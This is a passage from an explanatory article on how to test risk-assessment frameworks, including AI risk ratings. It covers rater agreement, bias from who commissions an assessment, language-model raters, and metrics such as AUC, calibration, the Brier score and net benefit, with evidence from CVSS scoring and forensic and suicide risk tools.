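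Aiken's results also include a clear case in which most respondents agreed but were inaccurate. For a program that predicts drug interactions, 76% of respondents chose medium autonomy, whereas the experts had chosen low.

### The same assessor nine months later

A much larger test comes from computer security. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor answers eight questions, such as whether an attack requires a user to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score and a band from "none" to "critical". Companies use the scores to decide which flaws to fix first, but that doesn't show whether the scores predict attacks.

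Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each. One scoring question, Scope, is whether an attack on one component affects resources beyond it. For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined Scope, about 60% of users answered no and 40% yes, and agreement was barely above chance. The researchers had picked questions that experts already found troublesome, so these results don't describe CVSS as a whole.

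Nine months later, 59 of the users scored two of their flaws again, and 68% of these users put at least one flaw in a different severity band. In total, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed (43%). Half of the repeated ratings were for weaknesses that can't cause damage on their own, which some participants thought CVSS shouldn't score. Without these, the share that changed is almost the same, at 25 of 59 (42%).

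More experienced users were no more accurate. People who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read it. A framework's publisher could put the guidance next to each question, as Wunder and colleagues recommend for the CVSS online calculator.

One participant admitted choosing an arbitrary answer to force a low score. Assessors who choose answers to reach a score they already have in mind might agree on the total while disagreeing on most of the individual answers. A reliability test should therefore compare the individual answers as well as the final rating.

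### Assessors who know who is paying

The disagreements so far could be random, but assessors can also differ in a consistent direction. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files with two standard risk tools. They led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution, and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

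The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that on one of the tools, a 40-point checklist of psychopathic traits, the average gap was about three points in each of the three main cases. In nearly a third of possible pairings, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. The experts were experienced and had just attended a two-day workshop on the tools. Not all of them favoured the side they thought had hired them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

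The bias was weaker on the more standardised of the two tools, which suggests that a framework with less room for judgement would also be less open to partisanship. Procedures for weighing evidence seem to help less. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 people with training in legal psychology a summary of a child abuse case and told them which party had hired them. This time the final credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. But those hired by the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those hired by the other side, and using a structured method for comparing hypotheses made no significant difference.

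Many AI assessors work for the company whose product they rate, which could bias their ratings even if they are honest. Researchers could repeat the experiment by giving every assessor the same file on an AI system, telling half that the developer commissioned the assessment and half that a regulator did.

### Agreement reached by discussion or by language models

If assessors settle their differences before recording their scores, the recorded scores will agree perfectly. In a study by Wunder and colleagues, two of the researchers sorted participants' comments into 21 categories. Before discussion, their kappa was above 0.75 for only 11 of the categories. After discussion, they agreed about everything. Only the figures from before discussion suggest how a new researcher would have sorted the comments.

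Discussion may still produce better ratings, because colleagues can catch each other's mistakes. In the CVSS survey, 55% of users reported that co-workers always or often review their scores. Testing a framework that relies on discussion means having several panels score without contact with each other, then measuring agreement between the panels.

The MIT pilot illustrates the risks of treating an agreed score as the right answer. After rating the ten incidents separately, the two reviewers discussed their differences and agreed on one label for each rating. The project then compared eight language models' ratings with these labels. On the AI Act risk level, four of the eight models matched the labels less often than expected by chance. The project had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, study the models' reasoning, especially where they had disagreed with the reviewers, and propose clearer instructions.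 With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels at least as closely as the two reviewers had agreed with each other on all five classification schemes.

However, the project had written the new instructions to correct errors on the same ten incidents it used for the final score, so the score may overstate how well the instructions work on other incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges the problem and plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

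The reviewers' kappa of 0.31 for severity was also a rather easy target, because it measures agreement between individual reviewers, whereas the models were compared with a label that two people had worked out together. If that label is about as reliable as the average of two reviewers' ratings, the formulas above imply that a third reviewer of similar quality would agree with it at about 0.38. A model could therefore score above 0.31 and still agree with the label less than another person would.

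Researchers learn even less from running the same model repeatedly. Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time when the project ran it three times on each incident, but a model can misapply the definition of "high-risk" in the same way on every run.

Agreement between different models is better evidence, but the models may share errors. Marino and colleagues compared ten models with the median expert on their 120 excerpts, and weighted kappa ranged from 0.624 to 0.863. The weakest, OpenAI's o3 mini, gave a higher compliance score than the median expert on 54% of excerpts and a lower one on only 2%. GPT-4o also tended to be lenient. Two models like these could agree closely while both approved systems that the experts would reject. Asking GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical" made it less lenient but worsened its match with the experts on every other measure.

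## How to score ratings against what happened

Assessors may agree on a system's rating and all be wrong, so the next step is to compare their ratings with a record of harm. Suppose assessors use a framework to flag some of 1,000 AI systems as high-risk, and researchers then follow all 1,000 for a year. In that year, 20 of the systems cause serious harm. The assessors had flagged 70% of those 20, but also 30% of the other 980.

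| | Caused harm | Caused no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 294 | 308 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 686 | 692 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Three accurate figures can give different impressions of the framework. Its publisher could advertise that 99.1% of unflagged systems (686 of 692) stayed harmless. A critic could reply that only 4.5% of the flags (14 of 308) were correct. A statistician might report an AUC of 0.70, which is well above guessing.

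### Which figure informs which decision

A regulator with enough staff for 100 audits a year can't act on all 308 flags, and a yes-or-no flag doesn't show which 100 to audit.

The 4.5% is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged systems that cause harm. It matters to anyone deciding what to do about a flagged system. Banning every flagged system would remove 21 harmless systems for each harmful one, which few legislators would accept. A cheap extra test for flagged systems might still be worthwhile, because they caused harm about five times as often as unflagged ones.

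The 99.1% is the *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged systems that stay harmless. An employer can use it to decide whether to use an unflagged system without further checks. But 98% of all the systems were harmless, so a system chosen without any framework would probably have been harmless too. The absence of a flag lowers the chance of harm from 2% to 0.9%.

Researchers can use the AUC of 0.70 to judge whether the ratings carry any information about harm, and to compare how well two frameworks rank the same systems. It doesn't help much with decisions about a particular system.

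*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful systems that the framework flagged, and *specificity* is the share of harmless systems that it did not flag. Both are 70% here. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity and specificity start from the outcome, which nobody knows when making the decision, whereas predictive values start from the rating. A legislator who wants to know how much of the harm a framework would catch still needs sensitivity.

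Most flags are wrong here mainly because harm is rare. In the earlier example, 20 of 200 hiring tools caused harm. If assessors again flagged 70% of the harmful tools and 30% of the harmless ones, they would flag 14 and 54. About 21% of their flags would then be correct instead of 4.5%, although the framework would be no better at telling harmful tools from harmless ones. A publisher that reports only sensitivity and specificity therefore leaves out the base rate, which the user also needs.

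### AUC as a comparison of pairs

To calculate the AUC, pair every harmful system with every harmless one, which makes 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs. In 9,604 pairs, only the harmful system has a flag, so the framework ranks the pair correctly. In 1,764 pairs, only the harmless system has a flag, so the ranking is wrong. The other 8,232 pairs are ties, and each counts as half, since a coin toss would get half of them right:

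AUC = (9,604 + 8,232 ÷ 2) ÷ 19,600 = 0.70

Ties make up 42% of the pairs because the framework gives only two ratings. If assessors had also recorded a score from 0 to 100, researchers could check whether those scores ranked the tied pairs correctly. Researchers can't do this for frameworks that publish only a tier.

When harm is rare, an AUC published alone can give a false impression, because a respectable 0.70 can go with flags that are nearly all false alarms. Some researchers therefore call the AUC misleading and often prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which is based on sensitivity and positive predictive value. Van Calster and colleagues reject this argument. They reply that the AUC measures only ranking, and that the alternative ignores the harmless systems that assessors correctly did not flag. The alternative also changes with the base rate, so the same framework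 could look better simply because harm became more common. This defence of the AUC is sound. However, no particular AUC makes a framework useful, because usefulness depends on what people do with the ratings and on the consequences of their mistakes.

### Good rankings with bad probabilities

Suppose the publisher also attaches a probability to each rating, giving flagged systems a 20% chance of causing harm within a year and unflagged systems a 2% chance. To check calibration, researchers group the systems by forecast and compare how many in each group were expected to cause harm with how many did.

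| Rating | Systems | Forecast | Harmful systems expected | Harmful systems observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 308 | 20% | 61.6 | 14 | 4.5% |
| Not flagged | 692 | 2% | 13.8 | 6 | 0.9% |

The forecasts imply about 75 harmful systems, almost four times the actual number. The AUC is still 0.70 because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

The same thing happens with real tools. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predict heart disease and strokes in British patients. Their AUCs are almost identical, 0.771 and 0.776, but the second model overestimated risk. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, they would treat 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 under the first model and 206 under the second. Researchers often miss such errors because they don't check calibration. *Violence risk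 assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies, of which 41 reported only the AUC and one reported calibration.

A tool's probabilities are often wrong when people use it in a place or period with a different base rate. If safeguards improved across the AI industry, last year's forecasts would be too high for this year's systems, even if the framework still ranked those systems correctly.

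Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. The publisher could replace 20% with 4.5% and 2% with 0.9%, then test the new figures on other systems. Adjustments like this can't help a framework that ranks the wrong systems highest.

When a framework gives many different probabilities, researchers usually sort the cases into five or ten groups of equal size. Ten groups would be too many here, because each would contain only two harmful systems on average. Grouping can also hide errors, since one group may combine very different forecasts. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a smooth curve of observed rates against forecasts, if there are enough data to draw one.

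### The Brier score

The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0, so lower is better. A 20% forecast scores (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64 if the system causes harm and (0 − 0.20)² = 0.04 if it doesn't. A 2% forecast scores 0.9604 or 0.0004. For the publisher's forecasts:

(14 × 0.64 + 294 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.9604 + 686 × 0.0004) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0268

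That score is close to a perfect 0, but any forecaster can get a low score when harm is rare. A forecaster who knew only the base rate and gave every system a 2% chance would score 0.0196. The framework's forecasts are therefore worse than giving every system the same 2% chance, despite the AUC of 0.70.

With the corrected forecasts of 4.5% and 0.9%, the score would be 0.0193, only 1.5% better than the base-rate forecast's score. The improvement is small because the framework doesn't identify which of the 308 flagged systems will be among the 14. Researchers should report this percentage improvement as well as the raw score.

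Assessors can't expect to improve their Brier score by misstating their beliefs. Suppose an assessor correctly thinks a system has a 5% chance of causing harm. A forecast of 5% has an expected score of 0.0475, where lower is better, compared with 0.0500 for a forecast of 0% and 0.0700 for a forecast of 20%. Statisticians call a measure with this property *proper*. The share of correct yes-or-no verdicts lacks it, since an assessor judged that way would do best by calling every system with less than a 50% chance of harm safe.

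### Weighing missed harms against false alarms

Neither the AUC nor the Brier score accounts for some mistakes being worse than others. Missing a fault that could ruin someone's life is worse than wasting a week on an unnecessary audit. *Net benefit* includes this difference through a threshold, the lowest chance of harm at which acting is worthwhile.

Suppose a regulator would audit up to 50 systems to find one harmful one. The threshold is then 1 in 50, or 2%, and the regulator accepts 49 unnecessary audits for each harmful system caught. Each false alarm therefore counts for 1/49 of a catch. With a threshold of *t*:

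net benefit = (correct flags ÷ all systems) − (false alarms ÷ all systems) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

For the framework, that is 14/1,000 − 294/1,000 × 1/49 = 0.008, so auditing the flagged systems is worth as much as catching eight harmful systems per 1,000 with no false alarms.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares this figure with the same figure for acting on every case and for acting on none. The next table makes the same comparison for three regulators with different thresholds.

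| Threshold | Unnecessary audits accepted per catch | Audit flagged systems | Audit all | Audit none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 12.5 | 15.1 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | −18.7 | −88.9 | 0 |

*Net benefit per 1,000 systems, in harmful systems caught.*

The most worried regulator should audit everything, because the framework misses six harmful systems. The regulator with a 10% threshold should audit nothing, because following the flags would lead to too many unnecessary audits. Auditing just the flagged systems is the best of the three policies only for thresholds between about 0.9% (the rate of harm among unflagged systems) and 4.5% (the rate among flagged systems). Two regulators with different thresholds could therefore accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether to use the framework.

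Inaccurate probabilities can make using a framework worse than ignoring it. A regulator with a 10% threshold who believed the publisher's forecast of 20% would audit all 308 flagged systems, for a net benefit of −18.7. With the correct figure of 4.5%, the same regulator would audit none of them and avoid the loss.

The threshold has to come from how harmful each kind of wrong decision would be, not from the test data. Vickers and colleagues describe the common mistake of finding the thresholds where a model does best and then recommending that people use those. Reasonable people may disagree about the right threshold. For one ovarian cancer model, Van Calster and colleagues report that doctors from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40% for advanced surgery. Researchers testing an AI framework could agree on a range with regulators and affected people beforehand, then check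 whether following the framework is the best policy at every threshold in that range.

The threshold also depends on how well the action works. If audits prevented half as much harm as the regulator assumed, the threshold should rise from 2% to about 4%, and the net benefit would fall from 8 to 1.75 per 1,000.

Assessments also cost money. To account for this, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking for the maximum number of cases one would put through a perfect test to find one true case, then subtracting the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. If the regulator would pay for at most 500 perfect assessments to find one harmful system, the deduction is 1/500, or 2 per 1,000, and the framework's net benefit falls from 8 to 6 per 1,000. If assessments were so expensive that the regulator would pay for at most 100, the deduction would be 10 per 1,000, and it would be better not to assess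 the systems.

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of the guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, lists four essentials for medical models. They are the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit, and a plot of the forecasts for cases with and without the outcome. AI risk frameworks that give probabilities could adopt the same list.

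### Why 20 harmful systems are too few

A study of 1,000 systems sounds large, but the sensitivity of 70% rests on only 20 of them. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give the usual formula for the standard error of such a share:

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 20) = 0.10

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The specificity is also 70%, but it is estimated from 980 systems, so its interval is only 67% to 73%. The interval is about 0.6 to 0.8 for the AUC and about 2% to 7% for the positive predictive value.

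These results are good evidence that the framework does better than chance, but they don't show whether it catches half of the harmful systems or nearly all. Adding 9,000 harmless systems to the study would not change the uncertainty about sensitivity, but adding 180 harmful ones would narrow the interval to about 64% to 76%.

Whittle and colleagues generally suggest a confidence interval no more than 10 percentage points wide. Estimating a sensitivity of 70% that precisely takes about 323 harmful systems. To find that many at a base rate of 2%, researchers would have to follow about 16,000 systems for a year.

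A common, less demanding rule of thumb is that external validation needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) reached this conclusion in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, using the records of more than two million British patients. They drew 10,000 random samples for each of twelve event counts, from 5 to 1,000, and compared the results with those for the full data. At a 2% base rate, 100 to 200 events would require 5,000 to 10,000 AI systems.

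Small tests can be badly misleading. One study of a model for predicting deaths after chest surgery reported an AUC of 0.95 based on eight deaths. Another study, with only one event, reported a perfect AUC of 1.00 and a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider the rule of thumb a starting point and prefer to calculate the sample size for each tool. In their example, a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, estimating the AUC precisely required 149 events, while checking calibration precisely required 408. They also simulated 100 small studies, each with about 43 events, assuming the model's probabilities were exactly right. Among patients given a 90% risk, the estimated rate of deterioration still ranged from about 60% to 100%. A small study can therefore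 make forecasts look better or worse than they are.

Researchers who can't find enough harmful systems could pool data from several countries or years. They could also count milder harms, which are more common, but ratings that predict minor errors well might predict disasters poorly. If no harm has occurred, researchers can still put an upper limit on its rate, but they can't calculate sensitivity or an AUC.

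### Errors that make a framework look better than it is

The most basic error is to test a framework on the cases used to build it. If a designer wrote 100 yes-or-no questions unrelated to harm, each with a "yes" for half of all systems, about six would by luck get a "yes" for at least 14 of the 20 harmful systems. A designer who kept those six would measure a sensitivity of 70% or more for each, but on new systems each would flag about half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones.

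*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for judging studies of medical prediction models, covers whether researchers relied only on such a test. It also covers leakage, where information from the building stage gets into the test. For example, leakage occurs if a designer sets aside 300 systems for testing but looks at their outcomes while choosing the questions.

Choosing the cut-off after seeing the outcomes has a similar effect. Suppose assessors score each system from 0 to 100, and researchers try every cut-off on the 20 harmful systems, then report the best one. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, using data from 44,503 people, about 10% of whom had major depression. They drew 1,000 random samples of 200 people, each with about 20 cases, and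 picked the cut-off that maximised sensitivity plus specificity in each sample. On average, this overstated sensitivity by 4.9 percentage points. In samples of 100 people, the chosen cut-off ranged from 2 to 21 on a 27-point scale, although every sample came from the same population. Fixing the cut-off beforehand eliminated the overstatement.

Different cut-offs found in different countries may therefore reflect chance rather than real differences between the countries. Researchers should fix the cut-off before seeing the outcomes and also publish results for the other cut-offs.

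Knowledge of the outcome can affect the ratings too. If assessors heard about three of the six missed scandals and changed those ratings to "high-risk", sensitivity would rise from 70% to 85% with no improvement in the framework. Knowing the ratings can also affect how people record harm. If they found all 14 harmful systems that were flagged but only three of the six that were not, sensitivity would appear to be 82% (14 of 17). Moons and colleagues ask about both problems. Researchers should therefore finalize the ratings before the outcomes are known and hide them from whoever investigates harm.

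Finally, researchers may leave out the baseline. A random choice of 308 systems would include about six harmful ones, compared with the framework's 14, so it is an easy baseline to beat.

As with the hiring tools, a simple rule may be harder to beat. Suppose researchers flag the 308 systems with the most users and catch 13 of the harmful ones. The framework then catches only one more, which could easily be luck. Researchers need to compare the two on the same systems, since an easier mix of cases can by itself give a framework a higher AUC in another study.

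## What testing has shown about clinical and criminal-justice risk tools

Researchers have compared experts with simple rules since the 1920s. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Burgess of 3,000 offenders on parole. For each offender, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) write that they know of no earlier comparison of this kind.

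In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared *clinical* prediction, in which a person makes a judgement from the facts, with *statistical* prediction, in which a formula, table or count turns the facts into a forecast. After a later critic corrected an error in one of the studies, the statistical method had done at least as well in all of them. In one study, counsellors predicted new college students' grades after interviewing them and reading an eight-page form and several test results. A formula that used only school grades and one aptitude test did about as well for women and better for men.

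Grove later led a much larger review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which covered 136 studies comparing people's predictions with those of formulas, on outcomes from psychiatric diagnosis to bankruptcy. The reviewers counted one side as more accurate only when the gap was about as large as 60% correct against 50%. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, people were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. The formulas' average advantage was about 10%. The people usually had all the information used in the formula, and more. Their training and experience made little difference, and the eight studies in which they were more accurate had nothing obvious in common.

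Formulas and experts tied so often that part of the case for formulas is that they cost less. Experts also often supplied the facts that the formulas used, so the studies don't show that experts are useless. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a scale added up 30 ratings, some of them as impressionistic as the psychiatrists' everyday judgements. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale had predicted the result for 90% and the psychiatrists' overall judgement for 52%. An AI framework could divide the work in the same way, with assessors answering specific questions and a fixed formula combining the answers. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment already does this, although someone would still have to test its weights.

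Few of these older studies concerned violence, and *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, a review of nine earlier reviews, was prompted by concern that the quality of the evidence on violence was unclear. Better evidence now comes from *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 31 studies that directly compared the tools with unaided judgement, covering 45,673 risk judgements. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgement, and the result held after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies.

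### Three ways to assess a person

In **unaided judgement**, a psychiatrist or psychologist reads the file, perhaps interviews the person, and gives an opinion. No rule determines which facts to consider or how much each should count.

**Fixed scoring**, also called actuarial assessment, settles both beforehand. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is a well-known example. According to *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised* (Wirove, Olver and Haag, 2022), the current version has 12 items, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with violent reoffending among the offenders in the original study. The offender's age at the time of the offence, for instance, is worth between −7 and +2 points. The total, from −34 to +46, places the person in one of nine groups, each with its own reoffending rate. The original version also gave lower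 scores to people who had killed someone or had schizophrenia, but many found those items counterintuitive, and the developers dropped them. Static-99, a tool for men who have committed sexual offences, works in a similar way and adds a point if any victim was a stranger.

In **structured professional judgement**, assessors consider a set list of questions but reach their own conclusion. The Historical, Clinical, Risk Management-20 (HCR-20) has ten items about the person's past, five about their current condition and five about their future circumstances, such as whether they are likely to have trouble coping with stress. In research, assessors score each item 0, 1 or 2, but in ordinary use they weigh the items as they see fit and rate the person as low, moderate or high risk.

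Reviews disagree about whether fixed scoring or structured judgement predicts better, but having some structure seems to matter more than which kind. For sexual offending, *The accuracy of recidivism risk assessments for sexual offenders* (2007) ranks fixed scoring first, structured judgement second and unaided judgement last. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, found that structured judgement did better than fixed scoring in independent studies of nine common tools. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment* describes another analysis in which the type of tool made no significant difference.

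### Fifty studies of patients who left secure hospitals

The review by Ogonah and colleagues covers people leaving forensic psychiatric hospitals, which mostly treat patients who have committed crimes. Staff have to decide when each patient can safely leave. The researchers found 50 studies of 36 tools, with 10,460 patients in 12 wealthy countries. Men made up 88% of the patients.

Results were combined only for tools with at least three independent tests, each with more than 100 patients. More than 400 tools exist for predicting violence and offending, but only four met this requirement for violent reoffending.

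| Tool | Independent tests | Range of AUCs | Pooled AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H10 (the ten historical items of HCR-20) | 3 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.72 (0.65–0.79) |
| HCR-20, version 2 | 9 | 0.63–0.77 | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) |
| VRAG | 4 | 0.57–0.74 | 0.69 (0.63–0.75) |
| Static-99 | 4 | 0.54–0.69 | 0.64 (0.53–0.73) |

At an AUC of 0.69, a tool ranks about three in ten pairs of patients in the wrong order. The intervals overlap, so the table doesn't show that any tool is better than another. Static-99 is at a disadvantage here because its designers meant it to predict sexual offences, although its pooled AUC for those was only 0.66.

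In the first two rows, the first ten items of the HCR-20, which cover a patient's past, ranked patients about as well as all 20 items. The other ten include items that need a fresh clinical assessment, so a hospital that wants only a ranking could save its staff a lot of time by leaving them out.

Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because researchers hadn't checked calibration. One failing is enough for a high-risk rating, and the reviewers concede that the checklist, written for general medicine, may be too strict for studies of crime. The rating therefore doesn't mean that the 49 results are wrong. But without calibration data, a hospital usually can't learn from these studies whether a patient with a stated 30% risk really has one. The only study that reported calibration tested FoVOx, a newer tool that one of the review's authors had helped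 to build.

Sample size is a more serious problem. About 12% of patients have a new conviction for violence within two years of discharge, so a study of 100 patients would include about 12 such convictions, far below the usual minimum of 100 cases. Across all the studies, including the small ones, AUCs for violence ranged from 0.39, which is worse than guessing, to 0.86.

Some of the probabilities that researchers have checked were far too high. Wirove and colleagues scored the revised VRAG for 478 people in Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible because of a mental disorder. The scores ranked people well but substantially overestimated how many would be violent. The researchers also describe an earlier test on men with sexual offences, in which 54% of the top group committed new violence within five years, compared with 80% in the sample behind the tool's published rates.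 A review board that relied on the 80% figure could detain people for longer than their risk justified.

### A new version that did no better

*Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients* (Coid, Kallis and colleagues, 2015) tested version 3 of the HCR-20 on 409 patients, all those who had moved into the community within one year from 32 medium secure units in England and Wales. The researchers scored each patient around the time of discharge and again after six and twelve months, using case files and interviews with staff. They then looked for violence in the same sources and in police records. In the first six months, 14% of the patients they could follow were violent.

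The scorers agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.92 for the total score, but eight of the 20 items predicted violence no better than chance. One of them was past violence, with an AUC of 0.49, because nearly everyone in a secure unit has a history of violence or serious crime, and an item can't separate people who all get the same score. A question on an AI questionnaire would be just as uninformative if every company answered yes.

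Coid and colleagues wrote that they were "unable to validate" the HCR-20, but its scores did better than chance. The AUC was 0.60 for the historical items and 0.67 for each of the other two groups of items, and the latter figure is close to the pooled results for version 2. A companion checklist of protective factors, such as self-control, did better still. Its total score had an AUC of 0.26 for violence, which is equivalent to 0.74 if a high score is read as a forecast of no violence. Coid and colleagues judged both tools severely because they wanted to know which problems staff should treat, and most single items were poor guides to that. They also tested scores rather than the final rating of low, moderate or high risk, which the HCR-20 is designed to produce.

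The designers revised the HCR-20 to make it more useful, but Coid and colleagues found that the revised version did worse than version 2 had done in earlier studies. One version's good record may not carry over to the next. This matters for AI developers' frontier safety frameworks because companies revise them often.

The study's AUC for current-condition scores rose from 0.67 to 0.82 when Coid and colleagues compared the scores with violence in the same six months instead of the following six. They argue that this reveals causes of violence that come and go too quickly for an earlier assessment to catch. They may be right, but they accept that cause and effect could run the other way. Staff who knew about an assault could also have been readier to describe the patient as having violent thoughts. The 0.82 may help staff understand violence, but it doesn't show that the scores can forecast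 it.

### When designers test their own tools

Singh and colleagues tested whether studies report higher accuracy when a tool's designer is among the authors. They collected results for 30,165 people in 104 samples and measured accuracy by the *diagnostic odds ratio*. This is the odds that a person who goes on to offend was rated moderate or high risk, divided by the same odds for a person who doesn't. A value of 1 means the ratings don't distinguish the two groups.

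The odds ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in independent ones. A tool that flags 60% of the people who later offend would also flag about 19% of those who don't if its ratio were 6.22, and about 33% if it were 3.08. A prison service that planned around the designers' results would get many more false alarms than it expected.

The finding is less certain than it appears from the two numbers, because only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers and the gap was no longer clear when the researchers counted moderate ratings as low. Designers could also get better results honestly, by training assessors better or testing a tool on the kind of people it was built for. Three-quarters of their samples measured violent offending alone, compared with 42% of the independent samples. Designers may also leave disappointing results unpublished. None of the 25 studies by a tool's designers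 or translators disclosed the connection.

Two earlier reviews had found no such gap. Designers of two of the tools wrote one review, and a student supervised by other designers wrote the other. Singh and colleagues criticise both reviews for lacking proper statistical tests. Even without that criticism, the pattern is uncomfortable, and it resembles the tendency of forensic experts to favour the side that hired them.

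A buyer should rely on performance figures from independent studies, because the tool's designers won't be there to train the staff or choose the cases. Often no such figures exist. Fazel and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, found 36 studies with 597,665 people. Twenty-seven of the studies were independent, but they included only 30% of the people. Two of the tools had been tested only by their developers, and two others had no eligible study. SBU's *Bilaga 2 Inkluderade översikter*, an appendix to a Swedish government agency's evidence review, lists this work's pooled AUCs for three tools as 0.62, 0.64 and 0.73.

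Ryland, Burghart and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage* that the evidence doesn't support routine use of most tools police now have, although some newer ones built on large datasets perform better.

### Suicide risk, where a weak result changed the rules

Mental health services have long sorted patients by suicide risk and offered more care to those rated high-risk. Large and colleagues, in *Meta-analysis of longitudinal cohort studies of suicide risk assessment among psychiatric patients*, pooled studies that followed such patients over time. The odds of suicide were 4.84 times as high in the high-risk group as in the lower-risk group. The paper also reports that results varied between studies and had not improved over the years.

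An odds ratio of almost five is of limited use when the outcome is rare. Suppose staff rate 200 of 1,000 patients high-risk, and 1% of the other 800 die by suicide over the next few years. With an odds ratio of 4.84, about 4.7% of the high-risk group would die by suicide.

| Rating | Patients | Deaths by suicide | Share who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 200 | about 9 | 4.7% |
| Lower risk | 800 | 8 | 1.0% |

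About 95% of the high-risk ratings would be false alarms, and almost half of the deaths would be among patients staff had rated lower-risk. If the hospital gave extra help only to the high-risk patients, eight people who went on to die would not get it.

In 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England, responded to evidence of this kind by telling services not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should get treatment or go home. It also advised against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk for those purposes. It said staff should instead ask what each person needs and how to keep that person safe.

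The odds ratio for suicide was higher than the 3.08 that independent researchers found for tools that predict offending. The comparison is rough because the two figures group patients differently, but it suggests that suicide ratings were not unusually bad at separating higher-risk people from lower-risk people. The main difference is the base rate. In the studies that Singh and colleagues collected, 31% of people offended again. According to Palo Alto University's summary, 41% of high-risk ratings and 91% of low-risk ratings from violence tools were correct.

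NICE withdrew the old tools without waiting for a better one. It could do this because every patient can have a proper assessment of their needs, whatever their rating. A regulator with 1,000 AI systems and enough staff for 100 audits can't audit every system, so it has to choose. It could still drop a rating that adds nothing and choose systems by number of users or at random.

### The case for keeping a tool that predicts poorly

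Defenders of structured tools say the tools have uses beyond predicting violence. A checklist reminds a psychiatrist to ask about drugs, housing and medication, and it gives colleagues a shared record to use in their discussions. Ogonah and colleagues note that US guidelines describe the tools as useful memory aids. They add that a tool could lead to a better plan for preventing violence if it helps staff work out why a patient might become violent.

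This defence is strongest for structured judgement, where a question can be worth asking even if the answer predicts poorly. The item on professional services and plans didn't predict violence in the study by Coid and colleagues, but a patient who leaves hospital with no plan should get one anyway.

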